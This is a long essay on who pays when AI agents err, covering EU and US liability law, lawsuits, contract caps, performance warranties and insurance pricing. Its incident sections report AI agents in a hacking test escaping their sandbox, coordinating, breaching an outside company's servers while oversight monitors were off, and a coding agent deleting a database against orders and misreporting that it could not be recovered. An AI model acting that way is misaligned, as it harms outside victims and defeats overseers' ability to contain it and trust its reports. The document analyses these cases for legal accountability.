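| What the claimant needs | Negligence | Strict liability | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| To notice the loss | Yes | Yes | The finished work looks right |
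| To trace it to the agent | Yes | Yes | The trace is poor, or there are other possible causes |
| To prove carelessness | Yes | No | The provider holds the error rates and costs |
| To prove a defect | No | For products | Nobody can say what correct work would look like |
| To prove causation | Carelessness caused the loss | The activity or defect caused the loss | Nobody can reconstruct what happened |
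| To prove the amount | Yes | Yes | Nobody knows what competent work would have achieved |

Removing the need to prove carelessness also solves the problem of the 50% fix, because the customer only has to show that the agent's error caused the loss, not that a particular precaution would have prevented the error.

Suppose customers notice 20 of the 100 errors, and half of those customers can prove negligence. The provider pays a total of $50,000 to ten customers under negligence, or $100,000 to all 20 under strict liability. The other 80 customers, who never notice their loss, receive nothing under either rule.

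### The European Union's product liability directive

The European Union has rewritten its product liability law to cover software. Directive 2024/2853 applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Products already on the market by then stay under the 1985 directive it replaces.

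Software counts as a product under the new directive whether it runs on the customer's device or online, and the preamble lists AI systems as an example. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release. The manufacturer also remains responsible for defects from later updates that it controls.

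The law helps claimants prove their case. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, which for an agent could include traces and test results. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage. If the claimant establishes a defect and the damage is of a kind that typically results from it, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

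In technically complex cases, a claimant may find it excessively difficult to prove the defect, the causal link or both, even with the company's evidence. The court must then presume whatever the claimant cannot prove, as long as the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. National courts will have to decide how far "likely" falls short of ordinary proof.

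These rules partly address the problem of uncheckable work, because a claimant can win without fully explaining what the agent did. But they help only someone who already suspects an error. A customer who thinks the tax return is correct has no plausible claim to present and no reason to ask for the trace.

The directive also leaves out most of the losses discussed so far. Only individuals can claim for their own losses under it, so a company could not claim if an agent wiped its database. Individuals can claim for death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property unless it is used exclusively for professional purposes, and for the loss or corruption of data that they don't use professionally, such as family photographs.

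The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, such as a missed deduction, even when the victim is a consumer. Claimants must sue within three years of when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Their rights normally expire ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

Businesses and people with purely financial losses have to rely on contracts and national law, which varies. French law fairly readily allows claims for financial loss caused by fault. German law generally requires injury to a protected interest, such as health or property.

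In 2022, the European Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped some of these claimants. It would have covered fault-based claims under national law, including claims by companies. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that the defendant was at fault and that the system's output caused the damage, a court could also have presumed that the fault influenced the output, provided this was reasonably likely. A customer might have met that test with a 50% chance that the fix would have helped. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement on the proposal, and withdrew it later that year.

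### American law: an excuse removed

The United States has no comparable federal statute, and most tort law comes from the states. Whether AI software is a product is still in dispute. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* describes a complaint with ten counts, including two for negligence and two for product liability. The product liability claims depend on whether the court accepts that ChatGPT is a product. The new directive settles that question for software in Europe.

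California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, limits what defendants can argue when a claimant alleges that AI caused harm. A defendant who developed, modified or used the AI may not argue that it caused the harm autonomously. Defendants keep their other defences and may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

Without such a rule, a court might have accepted that a company didn't cause the harm because its agent had decided independently, leaving the victim with nobody to sue. AB 316 prevents this but doesn't make anyone strictly liable. The tax provider can't blame the agent for a missed deduction, but it can still argue that it took reasonable care, and the customer has to prove otherwise.

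A federal proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would go further. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). In early December 2026 the proposal was a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Such liability suits cases where an agent attacks another company's computers. It would help the tax customer less, because the customer is not a third party and a missed deduction is hardly an action against anyone.

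### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were taking a test of hacking skills inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that none of the company's models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents that got stuck found a way onto the internet, shared their discoveries on an improvised message board, and searched other companies' systems for solutions.

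They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face had no part in the test, so it is an outside victim.

The public has an unusual amount of evidence about whether OpenAI was careless, most of it from OpenAI itself. An internal team had noticed agents reaching the internet in late May. Constantin writes that after another alert on 27 June, on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI also wasn't running its monitors of the models' written reasoning during these tests. It concluded that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a later experiment, the instructions and software surrounding the public version of ChatGPT cut the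 models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

A claimant could argue from this that OpenAI already had effective precautions and didn't use them. OpenAI says it deliberately left some safeguards off to measure the models' full abilities, and that the agents escaped a tested sandbox through previously unknown flaws. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during testing. Failures at other developers might help a claimant argue that the harm was foreseeable, and they wouldn't necessarily excuse OpenAI, because American courts have long accepted that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care.

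Tracing the attack was harder than detecting it. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and disclosed this publicly on 21 July. If OpenAI had not investigated, or had not disclosed what it found, Hugging Face might have had a well-documented loss but nobody to claim against.

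Finding out about smaller intrusions depended even more on OpenAI's candour. OpenAI (2026) said in an update that the models had also used four accounts on four other services, two of them only to read information, and that it would notify the services' owners. Someone whose account an agent has only read may never find out unless someone tells them.

### Who has sued, and who has paid

Hugging Face has not sued. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the agents' complete traces and provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence work. Constantin reported in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) describes the request as an alternative to liability and penalties, so the $100 million shouldn't be read as an estimate of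 the damage.

OpenAI worked with Hugging Face on the investigation and gave it access to a programme that makes OpenAI's models available for security work. By early December 2026 there was no public report that OpenAI had paid Hugging Face any money. Hugging Face therefore seems to have borne its own costs, even though OpenAI has admitted that its models caused the incident.

On 29 September Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued OpenAI under California's laws on unfair competition and unauthorised computer access. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that the group wants an injunction, a court order against such conduct in future. The group claims as its own loss the work and resources it diverted to responding to the incident. OpenAI says the suit has no merit, according to Constantin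 (2026) in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

The LASST case also shows a limit of AB 316, which prevents OpenAI from defending itself by saying that the agents acted on their own. Where a law requires knowledge, the claimant must still prove that somebody had it. The group alleges that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this with actual knowledge or wilful blindness. Courts have little experience in deciding whether an agent's written reasoning can count as proof of knowledge.

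California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the state's own suit on 16 November. It accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety, and of creating a public nuisance by endangering people with advanced models developed without necessary safeguards. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

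Bonta wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the practices he objects to. That could deter careless testing, but it wouldn't reimburse Hugging Face. The incident has already disrupted OpenAI's own work. The company paused some of its training, moved staff to security work, and still had its largest planned training run on hold in late August.

The European directive would be of little use to Hugging Face. It excludes claims by companies, and the main model in the attack was an internal research system that OpenAI never intended to sell.

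### Making the party in control pay

Many reform proposals start from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's argument in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. When an accounting firm buys its tax agent from a software company, this principle favors holding the software company liable, because it can make the $15 fix while the firm's only option is the $80 human check.

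Control is usually divided. The software company trains the agent, the accounting firm decides which documents the agent sees, and the client supplies the facts. Deciding who could have avoided an error requires reconstructing how it happened. If nobody can do that, a rule that assigns liability by control may leave the victim suing one company after another.

One solution is to let the victim collect the full amount from any liable company and leave the companies to divide the cost. The European directive does this when several companies are liable for the same damage. The victim doesn't have to work out each company's share, but a small deployer may have to pay first and then seek repayment from a much larger developer.

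Blycha and colleagues propose a registry that links each agent to an identified person or company and records the authority under which it acts. They warn that without one, strict liability could discourage companies from using agents, because the companies would have no practical way to manage or insure the risk. A registry would make it easier to find the right defendant, but it wouldn't reveal an error such as a missed deduction. It would also have little effect on agents that use stolen credentials, as those at Hugging Face did, unless the systems they enter reject unregistered agents.

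### Weil's proposal: paying for disasters through near misses

Weil is mainly concerned with catastrophes. In an interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he calls some harms "practically non-compensable". Nobody can collect damages after human extinction or a collapse of the legal system, and no company or insurer could pay for an accident that killed a million people. The prospect of ordinary damages therefore does little to deter developers from risking such harms.

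His proposal combines strict liability for advanced AI with compulsory insurance and punitive damages, which are damages beyond the victim's loss. The punitive damages would apply when an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that could have led to a catastrophe, so the developer would pay for the risk it took.

Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $100 billion, and that the same weakness has a 1% chance of causing a lesser accident with $2 million of damage. The expected loss from the disaster is $10 million. If the lesser accident happens, the court would have to add $1 billion ($10 million divided by 1%) to the $2 million for the developer to face the full expected cost of the disaster. This addition makes up for disasters too large for anyone to pay for, whereas the damages multiplier described earlier makes up for undetected errors.

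One objection to the proposal is that no court knows these probabilities. If the chance of disaster were 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10,000, the right addition to damages would be $10 million instead of $1 billion. A defender can reply that awarding only ordinary damages treats the catastrophic risk as zero, which is also an estimate and probably a worse one. That is a good argument for adding something, but it gives a court little help in choosing the amount.

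The US Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. Punitive damages of nine times the $2 million compensation would be $18 million. A 1% chance of having to pay that gives the developer an expected cost of $180,000, less than 2% of the $10 million. A statute that set out the formula in advance would give developers fairer warning, and a court might allow larger awards under it, but this is uncertain.

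The proposal also depends on someone bringing a claim. The Hugging Face break-in is a plausible near miss, since OpenAI calls it a "warning shot", but the direct victim chose not to sue. If punitive damages require a lawsuit by the victim, a developer might avoid them by settling quietly or by staying on good terms with the company it harmed. Legislators could prevent this by letting a public authority bring the claim.

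Critics also doubt that AI belongs in the same legal category as dynamite. Weil describes these abnormally dangerous activities as uncommon and able to create large risks even when people are careful. Using AI is now very common, so the argument doesn't extend naturally to uses such as tax preparation. It works better for training the most advanced models, which few companies do.

Strict liability might also discourage useful technology, because developers would pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, accept that different technologies need different treatment and suggest that the law could be relaxed for those that are demonstrably safer, such as future autonomous vehicles. For uncheckable work, showing that an agent is safer than the people it replaces would require a lot of checking.

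### Compulsory insurance

Liability doesn't help a victim if the liable company can't pay, so many proposals would also require insurance. In October 2020 the European Parliament called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, with compulsory insurance. It proposed capping compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for the other losses covered. The European Commission's 2022 proposal didn't include strict liability or compulsory insurance.

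Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance alone won't make companies bear the costs they impose on others, though some policymakers have treated it as a substitute for liability. A company that owes its victims nothing has no liability to insure. If it owes damages only for errors that are discovered, its premium won't reflect the ones that stay hidden.

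Faure and Li (2022) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance* that liability insurance shouldn't be the only form of financial security for the risks of new technologies, and that insurers face obstacles in supplying it. If a government makes insurance compulsory and insurers won't sell it, companies can't legally operate, so insurers in effect decide which technologies are allowed.

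For the largest risks, AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, through which investors would take on the risk of specified AI disasters, as they already do for hurricanes and earthquakes. The bonds would bring in more money than insurers alone can offer, but above some level of loss, only a state could pay.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets a set standard. Ohio has had one for data security since 2018. A business sued over a data breach can defend itself by showing that its security programme reasonably followed a recognised framework. Supporters of a similar rule for AI say it would give companies a clear target and spare courts from judging technical questions afterwards.

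The main objection is that the standard may be too low. Suppose it requires a $5 measure that prevents ten of the 100 errors. The provider adopts the measure, becomes immune, and has no legal reason to make the $15 fix that would prevent 50. Ninety errors a year remain, and the 18 or so customers who discover one receive nothing. Legislators can reduce this problem by updating the standard or by having compliance create only a presumption of reasonable care, which a claimant could rebut. Either change would make the protection less attractive to companies, who want it mainly for its certainty.

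Immunity is also a weak incentive when errors rarely surface, because it is worth only as much as the liability it removes. A strictly liable provider would therefore spend $15 a return to meet a better standard only if the surfacing rate exceeded 30%, the same threshold as under negligence. A government that wants the standard met regardless of the surfacing rate would have to make it compulsory and send inspectors.

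Some safe harbours also move the loss to another party. The RISE Act, a bill Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in the US Congress in June 2025, would protect AI developers from certain lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish technical information about their models. The reasoning is that a professional who understands a tool's limits can judge its output and remains responsible to the client.

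That works when the professional can afford to check. If checking costs more than the errors, an accountant will sensibly skip it on most returns and pay for the errors that clients discover. With the developer immune from lawsuits, the accountant's main chance of recovering that money would be a promise in the contract with the developer.

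## Contract terms: liability caps, refunds and performance warranties

In their standard contracts, the large AI developers promise at most that the service will work roughly as its documentation describes, not that its output will be correct.

### What the standard terms offer

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover business use of its models, require the customer to decide whether an output suits its purpose and whether a person should review it first. The customer must also warn its users not to rely on factual statements without checking them independently. Anthropic supplies the outputs "as is" and disclaims any warranty that they are accurate, complete or error-free.

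The contract limits what the customer can recover. It excludes consequential losses, meaning those that follow from the immediate loss, such as the sales a shop misses while its ordering system is down. It also excludes lost data, so Anthropic doesn't cover that loss if a customer's agent wipes a database. For any other loss, it caps recovery at the amount the customer paid in the previous twelve months. These limits apply to claims for negligence and strict liability as well as breach of contract, even if the loss was foreseeable.

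OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement had similar terms. The customer alone was responsible for judging whether outputs were accurate, and OpenAI warranted only that the service would match its documentation in all material respects. OpenAI also capped its liability at twelve months' payments, except for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, and accepted no liability for beta features. ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms, lists the same cap in the version dated January 2026, along with a rule that fees are generally non-refundable.

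Google Cloud also ties its liability cap to fees, and for products still in preview the cap is at most $25,000, with exceptions such as fraud and personal injury. It gives a one-year warranty on some paid software that customers run themselves, but the warranty again covers only whether the software matches its documentation, and the remedy is repair, replacement or a refund.

Consumer terms can be blunter. Microsoft (2025) makes users of its Copilot assistant "solely responsible" for actions they ask it to take and for any consequences, and says the product is for entertainment only. That clause doesn't apply to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for businesses, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft calls Copilot ‘entertainment only’ while charging $30 a month for it* (2026).

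OpenAI and Anthropic cap their liability at a year's fees. Articles about AI contracts often repeat that 88% of vendors cap theirs at the monthly subscription fee and that only 17% warrant compliance with regulations. tianpan.co's *Nobody Will Underwrite Your Agent* attributes both figures to "one review of AI vendor contracts" without naming it. Unless someone finds the review, nobody can tell which contracts it covered or how it counted them, so it is better not to rely on the figures.

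Both companies accept one risk without a cap. With some exceptions, they promise to defend business customers against claims that the service infringes someone else's intellectual property. This kind of loss is hard to overlook because it arrives as a lawsuit.

There is a reasonable case for capping the rest. A developer charges the same for a given amount of text whether the customer is writing a birthday poem or planning a merger, and it usually can't see how much is at stake. English law has followed similar reasoning since *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854), in which a carrier delivered a mill's broken crankshaft late but didn't have to pay for the mill's lost profits, because it had no reason to know that the mill would stand idle. If AI developers had to cover every loss, they would raise their prices for everyone, including customers with little at stake. The argument is much weaker for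 a company that sells finished tax returns, since it knows what its customers can lose.

### A twelve-month cap on the tax returns

Suppose the tax provider puts the same cap in its contracts with customers. Each customer pays $100 a year, so someone who proves a $5,000 error receives at most $100. With 20 errors surfacing each year, the provider pays $2,000 instead of $100,000.

With the cap, the $15 fix saves the provider 10 cents a return, and it would save only 50 cents even if every error surfaced. The fix is therefore not worthwhile to the provider at any surfacing rate, whereas without the cap it was worthwhile above 60%. A damages multiplier doesn't change this unless the law also overrides the cap.

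The provider has the same problem with its own supplier. Say it pays a developer $5 a return, or $50,000 a year in total, to use a model, and a faulty update raises the error rate from 1% to 2%. Customers lose an extra $500,000. If the provider has no cap in its own contracts and a fifth of the errors surface, it owes customers an extra $100,000. It can recover at most $50,000 from the developer for all the claims combined, and it would first have to show that the developer broke a promise, though the developer never promised accuracy.

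A liability cap binds only the people who agreed to it, so it doesn't stop an outside victim from suing. The law can also override a cap. Under the European Union's new product liability directive, a company can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person, although the directive doesn't cover a missed deduction.

Anthropic's terms also require arbitration and bar customers from joining class actions. If the tax provider's terms did the same, each customer would have to pursue a $100 claim alone, so hardly anyone would bother.

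### Getting the fee back

Customers sometimes receive more than their contracts require, particularly if they complain in public. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database of records on about 1,200 executives. The database belonged to the software investor Jason Lemkin, who had told the agent to make no changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly promised Lemkin a refund. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) points out that the refund depended on Masad's goodwill.

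Lemkin had spent about $600 on the agent, on top of a $25 monthly subscription. He got his data back by restoring an earlier version, which the agent had told him was impossible. If the restoration had failed, he would have lost far more, but a refund of his fees would have been the same.

PocketOS, a software company, lost more in April 2026, when a coding agent using an access token with too many permissions deleted its production databases in nine seconds. The backups disappeared as well, and the most recent surviving copy was three months old. Salangsang (2026) recounts the incident in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, which mentions no refund or compensation and is mainly concerned with whether any insurance policy would pay. A refund would have done little for PocketOS, because the price of a coding tool bears no relation to the value of three months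 of a company's records.

Deloitte Australia gave a government department a partial refund in 2025. The department had paid the consulting firm about A$440,000 for a report on the computer system that applies penalties to welfare recipients. After the department published the report, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that didn't exist and quoted a passage from a court judgment that didn't contain it. Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed that it had used a language model, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations hadn't changed.

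These errors surfaced because an outside reader happened to know the subject well enough to recognise a fictitious book. The department's loss is also hard to measure if it would have followed the same recommendations anyway. A refund avoids that problem because both sides know what the customer paid and don't have to work out what competent work would have achieved. This makes a refund the easiest remedy to agree on, but often the least useful to a customer with a large loss.

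Tax software companies' guarantees treat calculation errors differently from missed savings. Intuit has long promised TurboTax users that it will pay the penalties and interest if the software miscalculates. A customer who could have had a larger refund by using another method gets only the purchase price back, which might be $100 for a missed deduction worth $5,000. To claim it, the customer must have the return prepared a second time, an expensive check that the software was supposed to make unnecessary.

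Hua and colleagues also note that a customer making a claim against an agent provider may need logs that only the provider holds. A contract can address this by giving the customer a right to those logs.

### How a performance warranty works

A performance warranty is a promise about how often the agent is right, so it doesn't depend on customers noticing individual errors. For the tax agent, the provider and its customers (or a large accounting firm buying on their behalf) could set one up as follows:

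1. They choose a metric, such as the share of returns with an error that changes the tax by $100 or more.
2. They set a threshold, say 1%.
3. They agree on the data and on who measures it. An independent accountant might check 1,000 returns a year, drawn at random from those the agent has filed.
4. They agree on a payment if the agent misses the threshold.

If the accountant finds 20 errors in the 1,000 returns, the best estimate for the whole year is 200 errors, or 100 more than the provider promised. At $5,000 each, the extra errors cost customers $500,000. The provider could then cover the extra loss, including the part nobody would have noticed, by paying each of its 10,000 customers $50.

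But a taxpayer who lost $5,000 receives the same $50 as one whose return was perfect, which is poor protection for an individual. This would matter much less to an accounting firm that buys thousands of returns and takes responsibility for them all, because its loss per return is close to the average.

A provider can also buy insurance against having to pay. The German reinsurer Munich Re has sold such cover since 2018 under the name aiSure. Munich Re assesses an AI company's model and bears the cost if the model performs worse than the company promised its customers.

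Armilla, a Canadian startup, offers a similar guarantee backed by a group of reinsurers. Michael Giuliano of the risk advisers McGill and Partners, quoted in *Chatbots Can Go Awry. Is There an Insurance Hedge for That?* (Weldon, 2025), says the warranty pays if a chatbot operates outside its defined parameters and causes a financial loss. Under ordinary professional liability cover, the customer would have to sue the technology provider first.

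Faster payment is valuable, but requiring a financial loss can leave hidden errors uncompensated, which is the problem the warranty was meant to solve. If each taxpayer has to show a loss before the warranty pays, the 80% who never notice their errors still receive nothing, however high the error rate in the sample. A warranty triggered by the error rate alone also pays for errors that taxpayers don't notice.

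The choice of threshold also affects which losses the customer bears. Armilla gave the *Financial Times* the example of a chatbot that at first gave correct information 95% of the time and later only 85%, which could lead to a payment. This protects the customer against a decline, but if the chatbot stays at 95%, the customer still bears the cost of the one answer in 20 that is wrong. In the tax example, an agent that stays at its promised 1% error rate triggers no payment in most years, while customers lose $500,000 a year. They could allow for that loss when they agree on the price, but only if they know how large it is.

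A single threshold also gives the provider little reason to improve an agent that is safely below it. The contract could instead require the provider to pay $5,000 for every error that the sample implies, starting with the first. If the sample contained 1,000 of the 10,000 returns, each error found would represent ten errors and cost the provider $50,000. The $15 fix would then save the provider $25 a return, as much as it saves customers. This arrangement writes the random audit described earlier into a contract, so it requires no court and no estimate of *q*. However, the provider must have enough money to make the payments, and customers would probably pay about $50 more for each return.

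Providers have some influence over the measurement. An agreed set of test cases already has correct answers, but the agent may do better on those cases than on real returns, especially if its developer trained it on them. A random sample of filed returns avoids this problem, but the accountant then needs customers' private documents and may have to call customers to ask whether a home office is really used as an office.

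### How many returns someone has to check

A performance warranty works only if correct answers are available for at least a sample of the jobs. The parties estimate the error rate from that sample instead of checking every job, and the sample has to be large when the error rate is low.

Suppose the provider promises a 1% error rate and the customers want to know whether the real rate is 2%. In a sample of 100 returns, they would expect one error in the first case and two in the second, and luck could easily produce either number. A standard formula gives the approximate sample size, *n*:

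*n* ≈ [(*a* × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *b* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

Here *p*₀ is the promised rate and *p*₁ is the rate the customers want to detect. The value of *a* depends on how often the provider is willing to pay by mistake, and *b* on how often the customers are willing to miss a bad agent. If each side accepts a 5% chance of error, *a* and *b* are both 1.645 and *n* is about 1,550. If the customers accept a 20% chance of missing a bad agent, *b* falls to 0.84 and *n* to about 800.

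The table shows what happens with particular samples, at $80 a check.

| Returns checked | Provider pays if errors reach | Pays although the true rate is 1% | Doesn't pay although the true rate is 2% | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 26% | 40% | $8,000 |
| 400 | 7 | 11% | 31% | $32,000 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 5% | 15% | $80,000 |
| 1,600 | 24 | 4% | 6% | $128,000 |

A benchmark the size of DAPLab's, with 55 cases, would hardly help here. An agent with a 1% error rate would get every case right 58% of the time, and one with a 2% error rate 33% of the time. DAPLab designed its cases to compare models that make many more errors, and 55 can be enough for that.

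The number of returns to check hardly depends on how many the provider sells. Checking 1,600 returns costs $12.80 per return sold for a provider that sells 10,000, and $1.28 for one that sells 100,000. A provider with 1,000 customers would have to check every return. Statistical warranties therefore suit large providers, or groups of small ones that use the same agent in the same way.

Testing a warranty on a more accurate agent takes a larger sample. To tell an error rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2%, an accountant would have to check almost 16,000 returns, more than the provider in the example sells in a year. The loss at stake would also be a tenth as large. Once an agent is accurate enough, testing whether it meets the warranty costs more than the warranty can be worth, just as checking a single piece of work costs more than the check is worth.

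The calculation also assumes that the accountant catches every error. If accountants missed half of them, an agent with a 2% error rate would appear to have a rate of 1%. This is a concern because human preparers did badly in the undercover tests described earlier. Two accountants could check each return independently, at twice the price.

Some of the checking can be automated. Running the $2 recomputation from the earlier example on all 10,000 returns would catch the arithmetical errors, so the accountant could concentrate on facts and judgement. For work that nobody knows how to check, the parties can only warrant something else, such as response time or the number of completed jobs.

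### Paying only for results

Some companies charge for an agent only when it succeeds, which seems to make the provider share the risk. Intercom launched its customer service agent, Fin, in 2023 at 99 cents for each conversation it resolved. A conversation counted as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped or left without asking for more help.

By that definition, the conversation that led to the *Moffatt* case could well have counted as a success, because the customer believed the chatbot's wrong answer. Air Canada would then have paid the provider for the answer and the customer for the damage it caused. The provider earns 99 cents whether the customer leaves satisfied, misinformed or tired of the chatbot.

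Charging per result has a weakness when the seller controls how results are counted. Zendesk, which sells customer service software, has used a language model to assess whether the agent resolved each finished conversation. Running the model costs little enough to check every conversation, but the seller chooses the model and earns more when more conversations are counted as resolved. The buyer can guard against overcounting by having people review a random sample of the conversations.

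An outside event would be a more neutral test, if a suitable one exists. A tax provider might charge only when the tax authority accepts the return, but acceptance of an electronic return means only that it passed basic automatic checks, which a return with a missed deduction easily passes.

A provider paid a share of the customer's tax refund would lose money when it missed a deduction, even if nobody ever noticed. At a 10% share, a missed deduction that reduced the refund by $5,000 would also reduce the provider's fee by $500. Under almost every other arrangement, the provider loses nothing until someone discovers the error.

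Even so, a 10% fee is a weak incentive. If all 100 errors were missed deductions, the $15 fix would earn the provider only $2.50 a return in extra fees. The provider would need 60% of the refund to cover the cost of the fix, the same percentage as the surfacing rate needed under ordinary damages. The fee also rewards invented deductions. A false claim that adds $5,000 to a refund earns the provider $500 immediately, and the provider has to return it only if somebody discovers the false claim and the contract requires repayment.

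### Is a warranty a sign of good work?

Buyers might also infer a product's quality from whether the seller offers a warranty. The economist Sanford Grossman set out the argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981). The seller with the best product can offer a full warranty most cheaply, so it does. Buyers then assume that every product without one is worse than the best. The second-best seller therefore has to offer one too or be grouped with the rest, and so on, until buyers can take a missing warranty as a sign of the worst product.

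Grossman's argument assumes that a buyer can prove a failure at no cost and that failures depend only on the seller. But an AI agent's errors are often hidden, and many depend on the instructions and documents the customer supplied. A good developer may therefore have sound reasons not to promise accuracy to everyone, so the large developers' terms may not mean that their products are bad. Large customers may also negotiate better terms privately.

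*Cyber Warranties* (2020), by Daniel Woods and Tyler Moore, examines warranties in a similar market, security software. Buyers can't easily judge this software either, because a year without a break-in may mean that it works or that nobody attacked. Several security companies offered to pay if their products failed. SentinelOne advertised a warranty against ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, with payouts of up to $1,000 per affected computer and $1 million in total.

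Woods and Moore asked whether these warranties fixed the market or were a marketing trick, and they found good reason for doubt in the small print. Exclusions narrowed the coverage, and customers had to meet conditions to qualify. A company can advertise a large sum and seldom pay it if few real incidents meet the terms, so the sum alone is weak evidence of the product's quality. A record of no payouts could likewise be due to excellent software or strict conditions.

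Some exclusions are reasonable, however. In *A Theory of the Consumer Product Warranty* (1981), the legal scholar George Priest argued that warranties should leave customers with the losses they can prevent more cheaply than the manufacturer. By that reasoning, a security company may fairly refuse to pay when the customer ignored updates for months, and a tax provider may refuse when the customer hid some income. Exclusions for errors that the customer could not have found are harder to defend.

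What triggers a warranty payment also affects how much buyers can learn from the warranty. In the earlier example of a careful and a careless provider, a promise to pay for each documented error cost the careless one only $10 a return more. Suppose both instead promise to pay $250,000 if an independent accountant finds more than ten errors in a random sample of 1,000 returns. The careful provider, with errors on 0.5% of returns, has about a 1% chance of paying, at an average cost of about 30 cents a return. The careless provider, with errors on 1.5%, has about an 88% chance of paying, at an average cost of $22 a return. Each also spends $8 a return on the accountant.

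## Insurance: how an insurer prices an agent it cannot check

A provider that has to pay for its agent's errors can insure itself against the cost. The insurer needs to forecast what it will pay in claims, which it can do without knowing whether any particular tax return is right. Nobody claims for an error they haven't noticed, so a premium can be accurate and profitable while covering only a small part of the losses the agent causes.

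### From application to premium

Suppose the tax provider applies for a liability policy that covers what it owes customers for proven errors. Before quoting a price, the insurer asks about the agent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests asking whether the agent acts or only recommends, how closely people supervise it, and who in the company is responsible for its risks. Zhu would make autonomy a main factor in the price, because a model that drafts text for a person is a smaller risk than the same model with access to a payment system.

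Trout and colleagues also mention the "rule of two", a security guideline that allows an agent to do at most two of three things: read material from untrusted sources, access private data, and send information out or make important changes. A tax agent that reads outside documents, sees a customer's finances and files the return does all three, so an insurer might demand extra safeguards or charge more.

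The insurer then estimates the exposure (how much activity it is insuring), the frequency (how often that activity leads to a claim) and the severity (the average cost of a claim). Multiplying the three gives the expected cost of claims. The insurer adds a loading to cover its expenses, its profit and the cost of the capital it must hold in case claims are higher than expected.

| Step (invented figures) | Amount |
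|---|---|
| Exposure | 10,000 returns a year |
| Frequency (1% errors × 20% that surface) | 0.2%, or 20 claims a year |
| Severity | $5,000 a claim |
| Expected claims | $100,000, or $10 a return |
| Loading of 30% | $30,000, or $3 a return |
| Premium | $130,000, or $13 a return |
| Expected loss that never becomes a claim | $400,000, or $40 a return |

The $40 stays with the customers, as it did before the provider bought insurance.

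For agents, Trout and colleagues propose this outline of a pricing formula:

Premium = severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The system factor adjusts for the agent's design and safeguards, and the sector factor for the industry. The accumulation factor allows for the chance that many customers suffer losses at once. If all three equal 1, the $130,000 premium corresponds to a margin of about 23%.

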